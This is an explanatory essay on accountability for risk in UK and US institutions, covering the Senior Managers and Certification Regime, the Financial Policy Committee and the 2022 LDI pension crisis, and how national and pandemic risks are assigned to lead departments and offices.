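The one fine was on Jes Staley, chief executive of Barclays. In 2016 members of the bank's board received an anonymous letter criticising someone Staley had recruited, and he had the bank's security team try to identify the author. In May 2018 the FCA and the PRA together fined him £642,430, finding that he had a conflict of interest and should have stayed out of the matter. Barclays cut his bonus by £500,000 but kept him in the job. The case showed that the regulators would penalise the head of a big bank, but they did not need a responsibilities map to find him, because he had given the instructions himself. The FCA later banned him from senior roles in finance over a misleading letter about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. A tribunal upheld the ban in 2025 and reduced the accompanying fine from £1.8 million to £1.1 million.

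TSB, a high street bank, was a better test. In April 2018 it moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system. The system failed at once, disrupting every branch and a large share of TSB's 5.2 million customers. The regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in December 2022. In April 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, who had been TSB's chief information officer, £81,620. He had relied on assurances from the company that built and ran the system without making sure that TSB checked whether the company could manage its subcontractors.

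The regime was built for this kind of failure. Abarca had not caused the fault, but he was responsible for the area and had not taken reasonable steps to control the risk. The case took five years, and his fine was about a six-hundredth of the bank's. The regulators fined both him and Staley under the conduct rules, not the statutory duty of responsibility. Parliament had also made it a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison, for a senior manager to take a reckless decision that causes a bank to fail, but this offence does not apply if the bank survives.

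### What the PRA's evaluation found

The PRA reviewed the regime in 2019 and 2020. It surveyed its own supervisors and a sample of 140 firms, interviewed practitioners and advisers, and examined its regulatory data. Of the firms that answered, 96% said the regime had meaningfully improved behaviour, as did 94% of senior managers. About 70% of supervisors said it had helped them hold individuals to account.

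The firms' near-unanimity is weak evidence. The PRA itself advised caution in interpreting a regulator's survey of the firms it regulates. A manager who thinks the regime pointless has little reason to say so to the body that approves managers. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, added that the firms surveyed were fewer than 10% of the roughly 1,500 the PRA supervised. The sample size matters less than the respondents' incentives, since 120 honest answers would be enough to learn a good deal about 1,500 firms.

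An independent survey found a smaller change. The Banking Standards Board, an industry body, asked bank staff each year whether senior leaders in their organisation took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. The staff had less reason to please the PRA, but the survey had no comparison group outside banking, and the mix of banks taking part changed.

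The PRA's administrative data raise doubts about whether firms were reporting misconduct. A firm must tell the regulators when it disciplines someone for breaking the conduct rules, including by cutting their pay. In about four and a half years the PRA received 16 such reports about senior managers and 104 about certified staff. Yet between 2014 and 2018 firms reported nearly 400 events that had led them to cut a responsible person's bonus. The periods differ, and not every bonus cut punishes a breach of the rules, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that firms often dealt with failures without calling them misconduct. The PRA could not show that the regime had made pay cuts larger or more frequent.

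### Reform from 2025

By 2025 the government's main concern was the regime's cost. That July, the Treasury and both regulators proposed changes aimed at halving its burden on firms. The regulators' first changes, most of which took effect on 24 April 2026, were modest. For example, a criminal record check on a candidate now stays valid for six months rather than three, according to Forvis Mazars' *PS26/6* (2026).

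The larger changes need legislation. In *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), HM Treasury said it would remove the certification of staff below senior manager and the detailed provisions on statements of responsibilities from the statute, and leave the regulators to decide what to require. For some senior roles, firms would notify the regulators of an appointment instead of seeking approval. Most of the 58 responses to the consultation supported the changes. Some respondents warned that cutting too many senior roles could open gaps in accountability, particularly in complex or international groups, and wanted enough roles for key risks to "remain clearly owned".

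The Financial Services and Markets Bill, which would make these changes, entered the House of Lords on 19 May 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026), and was still before Parliament in October. On 22 October the regulators published their plans for using it. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reported the FCA's estimate that firms would save £229.9 million a year, about 53% of their compliance costs under the regime. Firms would still have to check that staff were suitable, and senior managers appointed by notification would still owe the duty of responsibility. The FCA conceded that the regulators could have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* raised a similar concern about the appointments that regulators would no longer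 approve. Consultation runs until 22 January 2027, and the FCA expects to bring in the new rules in the second half of that year.

These proposals keep named managers and the reasonable-steps duty but remove some of the outside checks. Moving the statement of responsibilities from statute into the regulators' rulebooks would also let a future regulator weaken it without a vote in Parliament.

### Do few fines mean failure?

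Critics such as Bovill take the small number of fines as a sign that the regime does not work. If hardly anyone is penalised, they argue, managers will learn that they are unlikely to be. The PRA replies that it runs the regime mainly through supervision. Sam Woods, its chief executive, said in 2018 that when the PRA set a firm priorities it would ask "which senior manager is on the hook to deliver them". A manager who has to answer that question may fix a problem before it harms anybody, and the fix would not appear in enforcement figures.

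Both accounts predict few fines, so the number of fines doesn't show which is right. Suppose that under an ineffective regime banks commit 40 serious breaches a year and regulators penalise two managers, while under an effective one banks commit 10 and regulators also penalise two. The share of breaches that lead to a penalty for a manager is 5% in the first case and 20% in the second. Regulators could publish that share and state, for every bank they fined, which managers the map made responsible for the failure and whether each was cleared, lost pay or received a penalty. This would show whether managers are held to account for failures, but not whether they prevent them.

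Evidence of prevention would have to come from comparisons. The regime reached banks in 2016 and most other financial firms in December 2019, so researchers could check whether complaints and rule breaches fell in banks before they fell elsewhere. The comparison would be rough, because banks were going through other reforms and the pandemic began three months after the other firms joined. Supervisors' files might provide better evidence. In its letters to firms, the PRA increasingly asks them to name a manager for each problem, and its staff could compare how quickly firms fixed problems with and without a named manager.

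Psychological research gives the PRA's reply some support. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's 1999 review of accountability experiments found that having to justify a decision did not reliably improve it. People thought harder and more self-critically when they knew beforehand that they would have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience that cared how they had reached the decision and whose own views they did not know. The reasonable-steps test meets some of these conditions, since managers know about it in advance and are judged on their steps rather than the outcome alone. But most of the experiments used students making small decisions, and bank managers often have a good idea of what the regulator wants to hear.

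There is good evidence that the regime has made it easier to find out who is responsible for what in a bank, but it is still unknown whether British banks do less harm as a result.

### The four parts in a bank

The regime's clearest advance is the duty to watch. Executives used to benefit from not knowing about problems, but now a manager can be at fault just for failing to look. Managers also have a duty to act, but the statutory version applies only where the bank has broken a requirement. If a manager lets a danger grow and no requirement covers it, only the broader conduct rules apply.

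A named manager's ability to act depends on how much power they really have, and a responsibilities map can name someone for a risk that people elsewhere in the group control. The company that built TSB's system belonged to Banco Sabadell, TSB's Spanish owner, so Abarca had to check the work of his own bank's parent group.

Managers answer for failures more often in meetings with supervisors and in decisions about bonuses than through published penalties. That may be enough to keep a careful manager careful, but it gives the public little information, and the changes proposed in October 2026 would leave regulators with less information too.

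The map also leaves out risks that arise between firms. In 2008 much of the danger came from how banks had lent to and copied one another, and every manager could have taken reasonable steps without anyone being responsible for that danger.

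## A committee made responsible for systemic financial risk

Systemic financial risk is the danger that trouble will spread between firms until all or much of the financial system stops working properly. It can build up while every firm looks sensible on its own. A bank that sells bonds to raise cash is being prudent, but if fifty banks sell the same bonds in the same week, the price collapses and all of them end up weaker. British law lists connections between firms, concentrated risk, and unsustainable borrowing as examples of where the danger comes from. A bank's responsibilities map leaves out these dangers between firms.

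### Three bodies and no owner

From 1997 until after the financial crisis, three British bodies shared oversight of the financial system. The Treasury was responsible for the law and for public money, the Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised individual firms, and the Bank of England was supposed to keep the system stable. Two parliamentary committees examined this arrangement in 2009, after the run on the mortgage lender Northern Rock in 2007 and the much larger rescues of 2008.

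The House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee concluded in *Banking Supervision and Regulation* that the three bodies' roles had been poorly defined and that it had been unclear who was in charge. Only the Bank and the FSA could have judged the combined effect of individual banks' actions, and neither gave this enough attention. The FSA concentrated on how firms conducted business, while the Bank had cut its financial stability staff, as UK Parliament's *Lords publish banking supervision and regulation report* (2009) noted. Mervyn King, the Bank's Governor, admitted to MPs that before 2007 the Bank had been wrong to avoid intruding on the FSA's responsibilities.

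The government's first reforms assigned responsibility for financial stability without providing the tools to protect it. The Banking Act 2009 gave the Bank of England a statutory objective to help protect financial stability. Ministers planned a similar objective for the FSA, and a Council for Financial Stability to replace the committee on which the Treasury, the Bank and the FSA already met. The House of Commons Treasury Committee thought the changes to that committee were largely cosmetic. It observed that many bodies now had formal responsibility for financial stability, whereas previously none did, according to UK Parliament's *Report on banking regulation and supervision* (2009).

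King was unhappy with his new duty. He had asked how the Bank was supposed to fulfil it and had received no adequate answer. The Treasury Committee's *Banking Crisis regulation and supervision* records that he compared the Bank to a church whose congregation comes to weddings and burials but ignores the sermons in between. He argued that warnings rarely work on people who would have to give up something profitable. If Parliament wanted the Bank only to publish reports, he would accept that, but he said MPs could not then ask after a crisis why the Bank had done nothing. He still agreed with the Treasury that it was too early to hand out new powers, because nobody had settled what they should be.

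### Orders, requests and explanations

The *Financial Services Act 2012* created the Financial Policy Committee (FPC) inside the Bank of England. An interim version had met since 2011, and the statutory committee began work in April 2013, when the PRA and the FCA also replaced the FSA. The Act makes the committee responsible for identifying and monitoring systemic risks and for acting to remove or reduce them. In a 2016 letter, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Britain's finance minister, told the committee that this responsibility covered systemic risks wherever they originated. The committee's actions must not seriously damage the financial sector's ability to contribute to economic growth.

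Bennett, Coppins and colleagues (2024), in *The contribution of the Financial Policy Committee to UK financial stability*, describe how it works. It has twelve voting members: the Governor, four deputy governors and another senior Bank official, the chief executive of the FCA, and five outsiders. A Treasury official attends without a vote. The committee's powers depend on whom it is addressing:

| Power | Who receives it | What the recipient must do | Example |
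|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the countercyclical buffer, extra capital that banks build up in good times | Banks, building societies and large investment firms | Hold the capital | Cut to zero in March 2020 so that banks could keep lending in the pandemic |
| Direction | PRA and FCA | Obey | Minimum capital in proportion to a bank's total exposures |
| Comply-or-explain recommendation | PRA and FCA | Act as soon as reasonably practicable, or give reasons for not doing so | A 2014 limit on mortgages that are large relative to the borrower's income |
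| Ordinary recommendation | The Treasury, the Bank itself, the Pensions Regulator and others | Nothing, in law | A request in September 2022 that the Bank act to calm the government bond market |

The committee can issue directions only on the tools that the Treasury has specified and Parliament has approved, which concern bank capital and mortgages. It can make comply-or-explain recommendations about anything the two regulators do, as long as they do not single out a firm. A regulator that declines a recommendation must explain why, so it cannot let the request lapse.

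Recommendations have been enough for mortgages. The committee has a power of direction over mortgage lending but had not used it by September 2024. It relied instead on its 2014 recommendation that no more than 15% of a lender's new home loans should be at or above 4.5 times income. The heads of the PRA and the FCA both sit on the committee, so they help write the recommendations they receive. The Pensions Regulator, which oversees workplace pension schemes, has no seat.

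The committee answers to Parliament and the public by explaining its work. It publishes a record of its policy meetings and a twice-yearly report on financial stability, and it replies to an annual letter from the Chancellor. MPs also question its members, as the Treasury Committee (2026) did on 14 July.

### How pension funds were forced to sell

The hardest test so far came from pension funds. About five thousand British schemes promise pensions based on salary and length of service. To calculate what those promises cost today, most schemes use the yield on government bonds, known as gilts. A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price, so yields rise when prices fall. When yields fall, a scheme's promises become more expensive on paper, and its employer may have to contribute more.

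Liability-driven investment (LDI) protects against this by holding assets, mainly long-term gilts, that gain value when the promises do. Many schemes were short of money and also wanted shares and other higher-return assets, so they put part of their money into LDI funds, which borrowed to buy more gilts than that money alone could buy.

Sir Jon Cunliffe, then a deputy governor, explained the danger to MPs in a letter of 5 October 2022. The steps below put amounts on the example that Cunliffe (2022) gave, in which a fund owns £100 million of gilts, half paid for by pension schemes and half with money borrowed from banks against the gilts:

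1. Yields jump and gilt prices fall by 30%. The gilts are now worth £70 million, but the fund still owes £50 million, so the schemes' cushion has shrunk from £50 million to £20 million.
2. The fund now holds 3.5 times as many gilts as its cushion would buy, instead of twice as many. To get back to twice, it needs £15 million from the schemes or must sell £30 million of gilts.
3. The schemes may have the money, but it is in other assets, and trustees need time to decide and to sell. This is slowest in a pooled fund, which many small schemes share.
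4. The fund sells gilts. Other funds are doing the same, there are too few buyers, and the price falls further, which takes everyone back to the first step.

If prices halve, the cushion is gone. The banks then take the gilts and may sell them too.

A scheme caught in this loop could still be better off overall, because higher yields also reduce the cost of its pension promises. Each scheme's trustees could therefore defend using LDI, even though the schemes together had made the gilt market fragile.

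On Friday 23 September 2022, the government announced large tax cuts in its "mini-budget". The yield on 30-year gilts rose by 1.6 percentage points in a few days. Before then, the largest one-day rise since 2000 had been 0.29 points. On Monday, fund managers warned the Bank of forced sales that might total at least £50 billion, in a market that normally traded £12 billion a day. By Tuesday evening, several funds expected to start winding up the next morning.

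Bank staff designed a rescue overnight, the FPC recommended it, and the Treasury agreed to cover any losses. The Bank announced on Wednesday that it would buy long-term gilts, and the 30-year yield fell by more than a percentage point that day. The Bank had bought £19.3 billion of gilts by 14 October, when the operation ended as planned. It had sold them all by January 2023 at a profit of £3.8 billion, according to the Work and Pensions Committee's *Defined benefit pensions with Liability Driven Investments* (2023).

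### What the committee knew in 2018

The FPC had looked at this danger four years earlier, in an assessment of borrowing by pension funds, insurers, investment funds and hedge funds that the Bank of England (2018) published in November. Staff estimated what 103 of these institutions would have to pay out at once on one type of derivative whose value moves with interest rates, if rates suddenly rose by up to one percentage point. Even in the worst case, the institutions lacked only £1.4 billion, or 9% of the money they would have owed. The committee judged the risk of forced sales to be "currently limited", but warned that supervisors lacked the data to measure the danger properly and asked for better monitoring.

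The calculation left out lenders' demands for more collateral when gilts pledged against a loan lose value. The Bank listed this as a limit of the analysis, and the same publication described borrowing against gilts as the most common form of LDI that used debt. The study therefore did not measure the main way the crisis later developed.

The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meetings* (2018) shows that, at the same meetings, the committee decided it did not need to recommend changing the boundary between regulated and unregulated finance. The Governor and the Chancellor had the assessment on their agenda that December. In 2019 the Pensions Regulator surveyed schemes about LDI, but it concentrated on large ones, and nobody set up regular data collection afterwards. Andrew Bailey, Governor since 2020, later admitted that the authorities had looked at 85% of the market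 but not the other 15%. The worst trouble in 2022 came in the pooled funds used by small schemes.

People outside government also knew of the danger. The clothing retailer Next, which had its own pension scheme, reported in 2017 that higher interest rates might force LDI funds to sell assets.

### Who held the powers

Cunliffe pointed out that the Bank did not directly regulate pension schemes, the LDI funds or their managers. The Pensions Regulator oversaw the schemes and their trustees. The FCA regulated the fund managers in Britain, but most of the pooled funds were based and regulated in Ireland and Luxembourg. The PRA supervised the banks that lent to the funds.

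The Pensions Regulator also had reasons to encourage schemes to match their assets to their pension promises. Its legal objectives include protecting members' benefits and limiting claims on the fund that compensates members when employers go bust, and matching helps with both. When Stephen Pugh, an adviser to trustees, asked it about a related danger, it accepted that the financial system might become unstable, but said its guidance assumed the Bank would keep it stable. The pensions consultant John Ralfe told the Work and Pensions Committee that everybody thought somebody else was "lying awake at night worrying about it".

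That committee concluded in June 2023 that the regulatory framework was "not fit for purpose when it came to managing systemic risks", and that the authorities should have done more about the risks identified in 2018. The Bank's review in December 2022 had also blamed missing data and a complex, fragmented regulatory system.

Cunliffe's defence was that yields had risen far more than ordinary risk management would have covered. This is fair about the size of the shock, but it does not explain the missing data or why funds had failed to rebuild their cushions while yields were rising earlier in 2022.

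Fragmented powers also explain only part of the failure. In 2018 the FPC thought the risk was limited, so it might not have used stronger powers even if it had held them. It had influence it did not use, because it could have recommended that the PRA make banks demand larger buffers from the funds they lent to, and the PRA would have had to comply or explain why not.

After the crisis, ordinary recommendations worked quite well. By the end of November 2022 the Irish and Luxembourg regulators expected funds to withstand yields rising by three to four percentage points. The FPC set a minimum of 2.5 points in March 2023, and in June 2024 it closed its two recommendations on the funds' resilience. These bodies had no legal duty to obey the FPC, but after September 2022 none of them could call the risk remote.

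A more lasting change has been harder to get. In March 2023 the FPC also recommended that the Pensions Regulator have a remit to take account of financial stability. The Work and Pensions Committee tended to agree but said much depended on what the remit meant in practice. The government and the regulator accepted a number of that committee's proposals in November 2023. But the regulator's statutory objectives, as listed in Actuarial Post's *TPR welcomes proposals to boost scale and value in pensions*, do not include financial stability.

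### The American council

In 2010, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council through the Dodd-Frank Act. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, and nine of its ten voting members run federal departments or agencies, such as the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The tenth is an insurance expert. The council must identify threats to financial stability and respond to them, but its members' agencies keep most of the powers over firms and markets.

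The council's strongest power is designation, which puts a nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision if the company's distress could threaten the country's financial stability. Designation requires a two-thirds vote that includes the Treasury Secretary's. The council can therefore assign a supervisor to a risk itself, whereas the FPC can only ask the Treasury to change the boundary of regulation. The council can also recommend rules to an agency, which must adopt them or similar ones, or explain in writing why not. In 2012 it proposed such a recommendation on money market funds but never made it final, and the SEC wrote its own rules in 2014.

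The council designated four companies: the insurers AIG, Prudential Financial and MetLife, and the lender GE Capital. MetLife sued, and in March 2016 a federal judge, Rosemary Collyer, cancelled its designation. She ruled that the council had departed from its own guidance by not assessing how likely MetLife was to get into financial difficulty, and had refused to consider what designation would cost the company. The government dropped its appeal in 2018. The council had released GE Capital in 2016, after the company shrank, and it released AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018, leaving no company designated.

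Its policy has since changed with the presidency. In 2019 the council adopted guidance that favoured dealing with risky activities before designating any firm, and in 2023 it removed that preference. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent changed course again in 2025, arguing that excessive regulation can weaken stability by holding back growth. Designations were on the council's agenda in July 2026. At its September meeting, Treasury staff reported that the financial system remained resilient, and banking regulators described their work to simplify the rules, according to *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026). The council also approved a budget of $9.3 million for the next financial year.

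Designation would probably not have prevented the British crisis. It applies to single companies, and the danger in 2022 came from many funds doing the same thing, most of them too small to threaten the system alone. The council's record also shows how much this kind of ownership depends on the chair. Members bring their own agencies' priorities, and the Treasury Secretary, who chairs the council, can block any designation. In Britain, the Treasury attends FPC meetings but cannot outvote or block the committee.

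### Owning a risk without the powers to reduce it

In September 2022 the FPC owned systemic risk in the sense that the law named it and MPs asked it for explanations, but other bodies controlled most of the ways to reduce the LDI risk beforehand. The Bank's own tool was to buy gilts once the market was failing, which is close to what King meant by "burials".

Naming an owner can make this worse, as it did in the invented example of shared blame. The Pensions Regulator's reply to Pugh is partly similar, because the regulator had a reason to leave stability out of its own guidance when another body was responsible for it.

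A gap can also open when a regulator has powers but another body decides which companies they cover. Parliament has given the Bank and the FCA powers to investigate outside companies that provide critical services to finance, including cloud and AI providers. The Treasury chooses the companies. When the Treasury Committee reported in January 2026, more than a year after the scheme began, the government had not chosen any, according to Financial Planning Today's *Financial overseers’ approach to AI risks ‘serious harm’*.

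The FPC's next test may come from the gilt market. City AM's *Growing threats to UK financial stability* reported that by late 2025 the Bank was worried about hedge funds that borrow heavily against gilts. The FPC is better placed to address the risk this time, because the PRA and the FCA regulate many of the banks and fund managers involved.

### The committee and the four parts

The FPC's strongest part is its duty under the Act to look for systemic risks, and the committee did find this one. But it depended on other bodies for data, and they were slow to collect it.

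The committee also has a duty to act, which the Bank of England lacked in 2009. But a recommendation counts as action even if the recipient does little, and in 2018 the committee only asked for better monitoring. It has strong powers over banks and mortgages but much weaker ones over pension schemes and foreign-based funds.

The committee answers for failure in public and in some detail, but the law sets no penalty for misjudging a risk. It is also hard to tell who misjudged it, because the committee tries to decide by consensus. By September 2024 it had never needed a vote, so no tally showed which members, if any, had wanted to do more.

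## Lead departments and the national risk register

The Financial Policy Committee covers risks to financial stability. For pandemics, floods, power cuts and dozens of other risks, the British government keeps a register, scores each risk and assigns it to a lead department. On paper, this leaves little room for a risk to go unclaimed. Covid-19 was a hard test of the method because pandemic influenza had been near the top of the register for years and the health department was responsible for it.

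### From a secret assessment to a risk owner

The process begins with the National Security Risk Assessment, a classified study of the most serious sudden dangers facing the country over the next two to five years. For each risk, the department that owns it writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, meaning the worst version of the event that is still plausible. It then scores the risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, and panels of outside experts challenge the result. Departments and local emergency planners use the assessment to decide what to prepare for. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the other departments, used to update the assessment every two years and now updates it several times a year.

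The National Risk Register is the public version. The latest edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July. It covers 87 risks and eight linked scenarios, but leaves out some risks that are too sensitive to publish. A separate analysis of chronic risks covers slow-moving problems, such as climate change and the effects of artificial intelligence.

The UK Cabinet Office designates a lead department for each risk, usually the one that already makes policy on the subject. The government lists these departments in *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies* (2023). A lead department has to look out for the risk, assess it, try to prevent it, write and rehearse plans, and coordinate the response and recovery. The lead can change between phases. In England, the environment department leads the response to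 a flood, and the housing department leads the recovery.

If no department clearly leads on an emergency, the Cabinet Office advises the Prime Minister which one to choose and runs the response in the meantime. Under older guidance, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) has published, a Cabinet Office team similarly took on assessment wherever the lead was unclear. A default owner is a simple remedy for the kind of confusion seen at Dudgeons Wharf, where officials were still working out which inspectorate was responsible when the site exploded.

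A lead department "does not take sole responsibility for a given risk". It must identify the other departments involved, agree who does what and coordinate the work, but it cannot give orders to another minister's department.

Each risk is also supposed to have an owner within its lead department. In December 2025 an MP asked several departments who their chief risk officer for national security risks was. Karin Smyth (2025), in *Department of Health and Social Care*, answered that every risk in the register had a designated owner within the lead department, but gave no name or post. Richards (2025), in *Ministry of Justice*, added that ministers and each department's accounting officer, the official who answers to Parliament for its spending, were ultimately responsible. The science department's reply gave no name either. Only Murray (2025), in *Department for Culture, Media and Sport*,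 identified a post, the department's chief operating officer. None of the answers identified the owners of individual risks, though the MP had not asked for them.

### The pandemic entry

The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives these details for a pandemic:

| Item | Pandemic |
|---|---|
| Number in the register | 56 |
| Likelihood | 4 out of 5, a 5–25% chance within five years |
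| Impact | 5 out of 5, "catastrophic" |
| Worst-case scenario | An unknown disease makes up to half the population ill |
| Owner | Not given |

In the previous edition of the register, the scenario had 1.34 million people in hospital and about 840,000 deaths. These figures assume that half of a population of about 67 million catches the disease, and that 4% of those infected need hospital care and 2.5% die. The scenario also assumes that neither the government nor the public does anything that slows the disease, so it describes the size of the threat and is not a forecast.

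Officials get more information than the public. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Human, Animal and Plant Disease* (2024) reproduces pages from a restricted version of the assessment written after Covid-19. The pandemic entry is headed "Pandemic R78 - DHSC", where DHSC stands for the Department of Health and Social Care. It scores the impact at 103 out of 145 points across seven kinds of harm and lists what the country would need to respond, such as contact tracing that can expand quickly.

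Unlike the restricted version, the public register does not list the lead department beside each risk. Adding it would reveal nothing secret, because the public can already find it in the separate list of roles. But even the restricted version lists a department, whereas a bank's responsibilities map has to name a person.

### Covid-19

Before 2020 the health department led on pandemics, and its plan was a 2011 strategy for influenza. The 2017 register warned that a flu pandemic could kill up to 750,000 people, while its separate entry for new infectious diseases had a scenario of up to 100 deaths. The new coronavirus fell under the second entry, but its scale was much closer to that of the flu scenario.

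Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, published its first report, *Module 1*, in July 2024. Hallett (2024) noted that in 2019 people in Britain and abroad widely believed the country was one of the best prepared in the world, but she concluded that it had been ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency. Her accompanying statement described the 2011 strategy as outdated and hard to adapt. Nobody had properly tested it, and in 2020 the government neither applied nor adapted it before abandoning it.

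She also criticised how government had divided the work. She used the term "whole-system civil emergency" for an event that affects every part of government and society at once. The National Audit Office's *The government's preparedness for the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021) had already described how the Cabinet Office allocated national risks to departments, which managed them according to how much risk they were willing to accept. The health department planned for the effects on health and social care, while other departments were responsible for the effects on their own areas. The auditors found that the government had no detailed plans for supporting people's jobs or coping with closed schools, both of which lay outside the health department's remit, or for shielding the most vulnerable people at home.

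Michael Gove, a former Cabinet Office minister, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that too much had been asked of the health department early on. According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*, the inquiry's report judged the lead-department model "not appropriate" for whole-system emergencies. The inquiry recommended abolishing the model for such emergencies and having the Cabinet Office lead preparations instead. The Cabinet Office would also monitor other departments' readiness, help them correct problems, and take unresolved issues to a committee of ministers. Hallett, the inquiry's chair, said her most important recommendation was a new independent body, set up by law, to assess the country's readiness.

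### Why the government kept the model

The UK government (2025) replied in January. It agreed that the Cabinet Office should do more, but kept the lead-department model even for catastrophic risks. It argued mainly that responsibility works best with the body that has the knowledge, contacts and powers to act. The health department, for example, already works with hospitals, laboratories and public health experts. The Cabinet Office has a small staff and no hospitals, so making it responsible would not have given it the means to act.

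In a July update, the UK government (2025) said that if the Cabinet Office duplicated the work of lead departments, nobody would be sure who was planning what or whom to contact. In its example of a national power cut, the energy department would work with the company that operates the electricity system to restore supply, while other departments dealt with the effects on places such as schools and hospitals. The Cabinet Office would coordinate the whole response and make sure ministers could take decisions quickly. Putting it in charge of the electricity network as well would distract it from that work.

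The Cabinet Office would, however, become co-lead for every whole-system risk. It now co-chairs boards on several catastrophic risks with the lead departments. With their help, it has written an internal plan for each such risk, setting out when it would take over the response and who would then do what. These plans supplement *The Amber Book*, the government's general crisis handbook, which the Cabinet Office revised in April 2025.

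The government's argument about expertise is a good one, and it could have added another from its own record. Before Covid-19, the Cabinet Office moved 56 of the 94 staff in its emergency planning team to prepare for a no-deal Brexit, which left fewer people to plan for anything else, including a pandemic. If the Cabinet Office had been solely responsible for pandemic preparations in 2019, those preparations might have suffered even more.

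The reply is weaker on what happens when other departments are unprepared. The Cabinet Office was already responsible for coordinating emergency planning before 2020, but its coordination did not produce the missing plans. Regular joint boards and written trigger points are improvements, but "co-lead" is vague. The government has not made the Cabinet Office and its partner department each answerable for the whole risk, as senior bankers who share a responsibility are, so each could blame the other after a failure.

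### Progress since the reply

The government had also promised to put departments' duties in writing. In January 2025 it committed to publishing guidance on managing catastrophic risks. By July that year the guidance had become part of a broader document, the Lead Government Department Expectations, which would set minimum standards for lead departments and was due by the end of 2025. The Cabinet Office's July 2026 implementation report, *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), moved the date to that autumn. The UK government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026), on its response to the Grenfell Tower inquiry, gave the date as October to December.

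The September report also marked as complete a recommendation to revise and shorten the government's emergency guidance. The government counted this as done because it had reviewed the guidance and set out a programme for rewriting it, although urgent updates, including the expectations for lead departments, were still to come. This is a small example of the fig leaf that Hood and Rothstein warned about.

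Work on pandemics themselves has gone further. Exercise Pegasus, in autumn 2025, was the largest pandemic exercise the country had held. It involved all government departments, the devolved governments and local emergency planners. Its early findings went into a new pandemic strategy in March 2026, which replaced the 2011 influenza strategy. According to HEFMA's *Future pandemic preparedness stepped up in new strategy*, about £1 billion of investment in health protection backs it. The strategy covers every way a disease can spread, and the health department leads its implementation.

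Outside scrutiny has developed more slowly. The independent body Hallett recommended does not exist. *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* (Markson, 2025) reports that ministers accepted the need for independent advice but stressed that the government would remain accountable for policy and spending. The Cabinet Office has instead committed to having panels of outside experts examine plans for whole-system risks. It ran a pilot in December 2025 but had not launched the full programme by July 2026. For the first time, a dedicated team also challenged the government's review of its 23 emergency response capabilities, but the review's results remain internal.

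Hallett asked for a public report within three months of each exercise. The government aims to publish its findings from Pegasus in winter 2026, about a year after the exercise ended. Until then, the public can't compare departments' performance with the commitments in their plans.

### The White House office with no staff

Congress took the opposite approach and created a central coordinator. The PREVENT Pandemics Act, passed in December 2022, set up the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in the White House. Its main duties, according to the law-firm blog Daily Intake, were to advise the President on pandemic policy and drive coordination between federal agencies. It also had to report to Congress. When the office opened in 2023, it took over the work of the White House teams on Covid-19 and mpox, HSToday reported. Its first director was Paul Friedrichs, a doctor and retired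 Air Force major general.

Until January 2025 the office held regular meetings at which agencies shared their plans for bird flu and other threats. Brenda Goodman of CNN put its staff at about 20 in a March 2025 report, while a later report counted 15 at its peak in 2024. When Goodman's report came out, the office was about to be reduced to one person, and it was unclear whom that person reported to.

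The new administration named Gerald Parker, a veterinarian with long experience in government, to lead the office, but he resigned. The health policy publication Think Global Health counted the office as having had no director since the inauguration. According to NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*, the office was empty from mid-2025 until early July 2026, when the administration appointed Sara Brenner, a former FDA official. A former White House official told NOTUS that nobody could run the office "as an army of one".

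On 30 November 2026 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced that Brenner would become acting head of the FDA (ABC News, *What to know about acting FDA Commissioner Dr. Sara Brenner*, 2026). Some analysts think her return makes it almost certain that the FDA will have no permanent head for the rest of the President's term (Gardner, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*, 2026). The pandemic office will again have no director unless she does both jobs or the White House appoints a successor.

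The White House says that three of its councils, including the National Security Council, are handling pandemic preparedness with the agencies. That may be true of day-to-day responses. In 2025 and 2026 the country dealt with a record measles outbreak and with hantavirus on a cruise ship, and nobody can show how much better a staffed office would have done.

The evidence of harm is clearer for slower work that needs several agencies to agree. In 2025 the President ordered new rules for research that could make diseases more dangerous, with deadlines of 90, 120 and 180 days. The rules were still unfinished in July 2026. A former official blamed turnover among the staff who handle such issues at the National Security Council and the White House science office. This is one person's explanation, and the science office was responsible for the rules, not the pandemic office. But the pandemic office's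 job was to coordinate agencies on such policies, and it had helped to get them finished under the previous administration.

The Act did not stop the office from emptying. Congress could create the post, but the President still had to appoint someone, and that person needed enough influence and staff. A department with thousands of employees is much harder to empty, which supports the British government's decision to keep the health department in the lead. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) called in September for the administration to restore the White House's own capacity. Unless a law makes staffing compulsory, the next president could let that capacity lapse again.

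### When one lead is enough

A single lead department works well when it controls most of what the response needs. If volcanic ash grounds flights, the Met Office (Britain's weather service) identifies the danger, and the transport department does nearly everything else. Few other departments need a plan, so the lead can just ask each of them for one.

The more departments a response depends on, the less likely it is that all their plans are sound. Suppose each department has a 90% chance of having a sound plan, independently of the others, and every plan is essential. The chance that all the plans are sound is 81% with two departments and 43% with eight. If an inspector checks all eight plans and raises each one's chance of being sound to 98%, the chance that all are sound rises to 85%. In a real emergency, a country may cope with one bad plan, but the example shows why a whole-system risk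 needs an inspector as well as a lead department.

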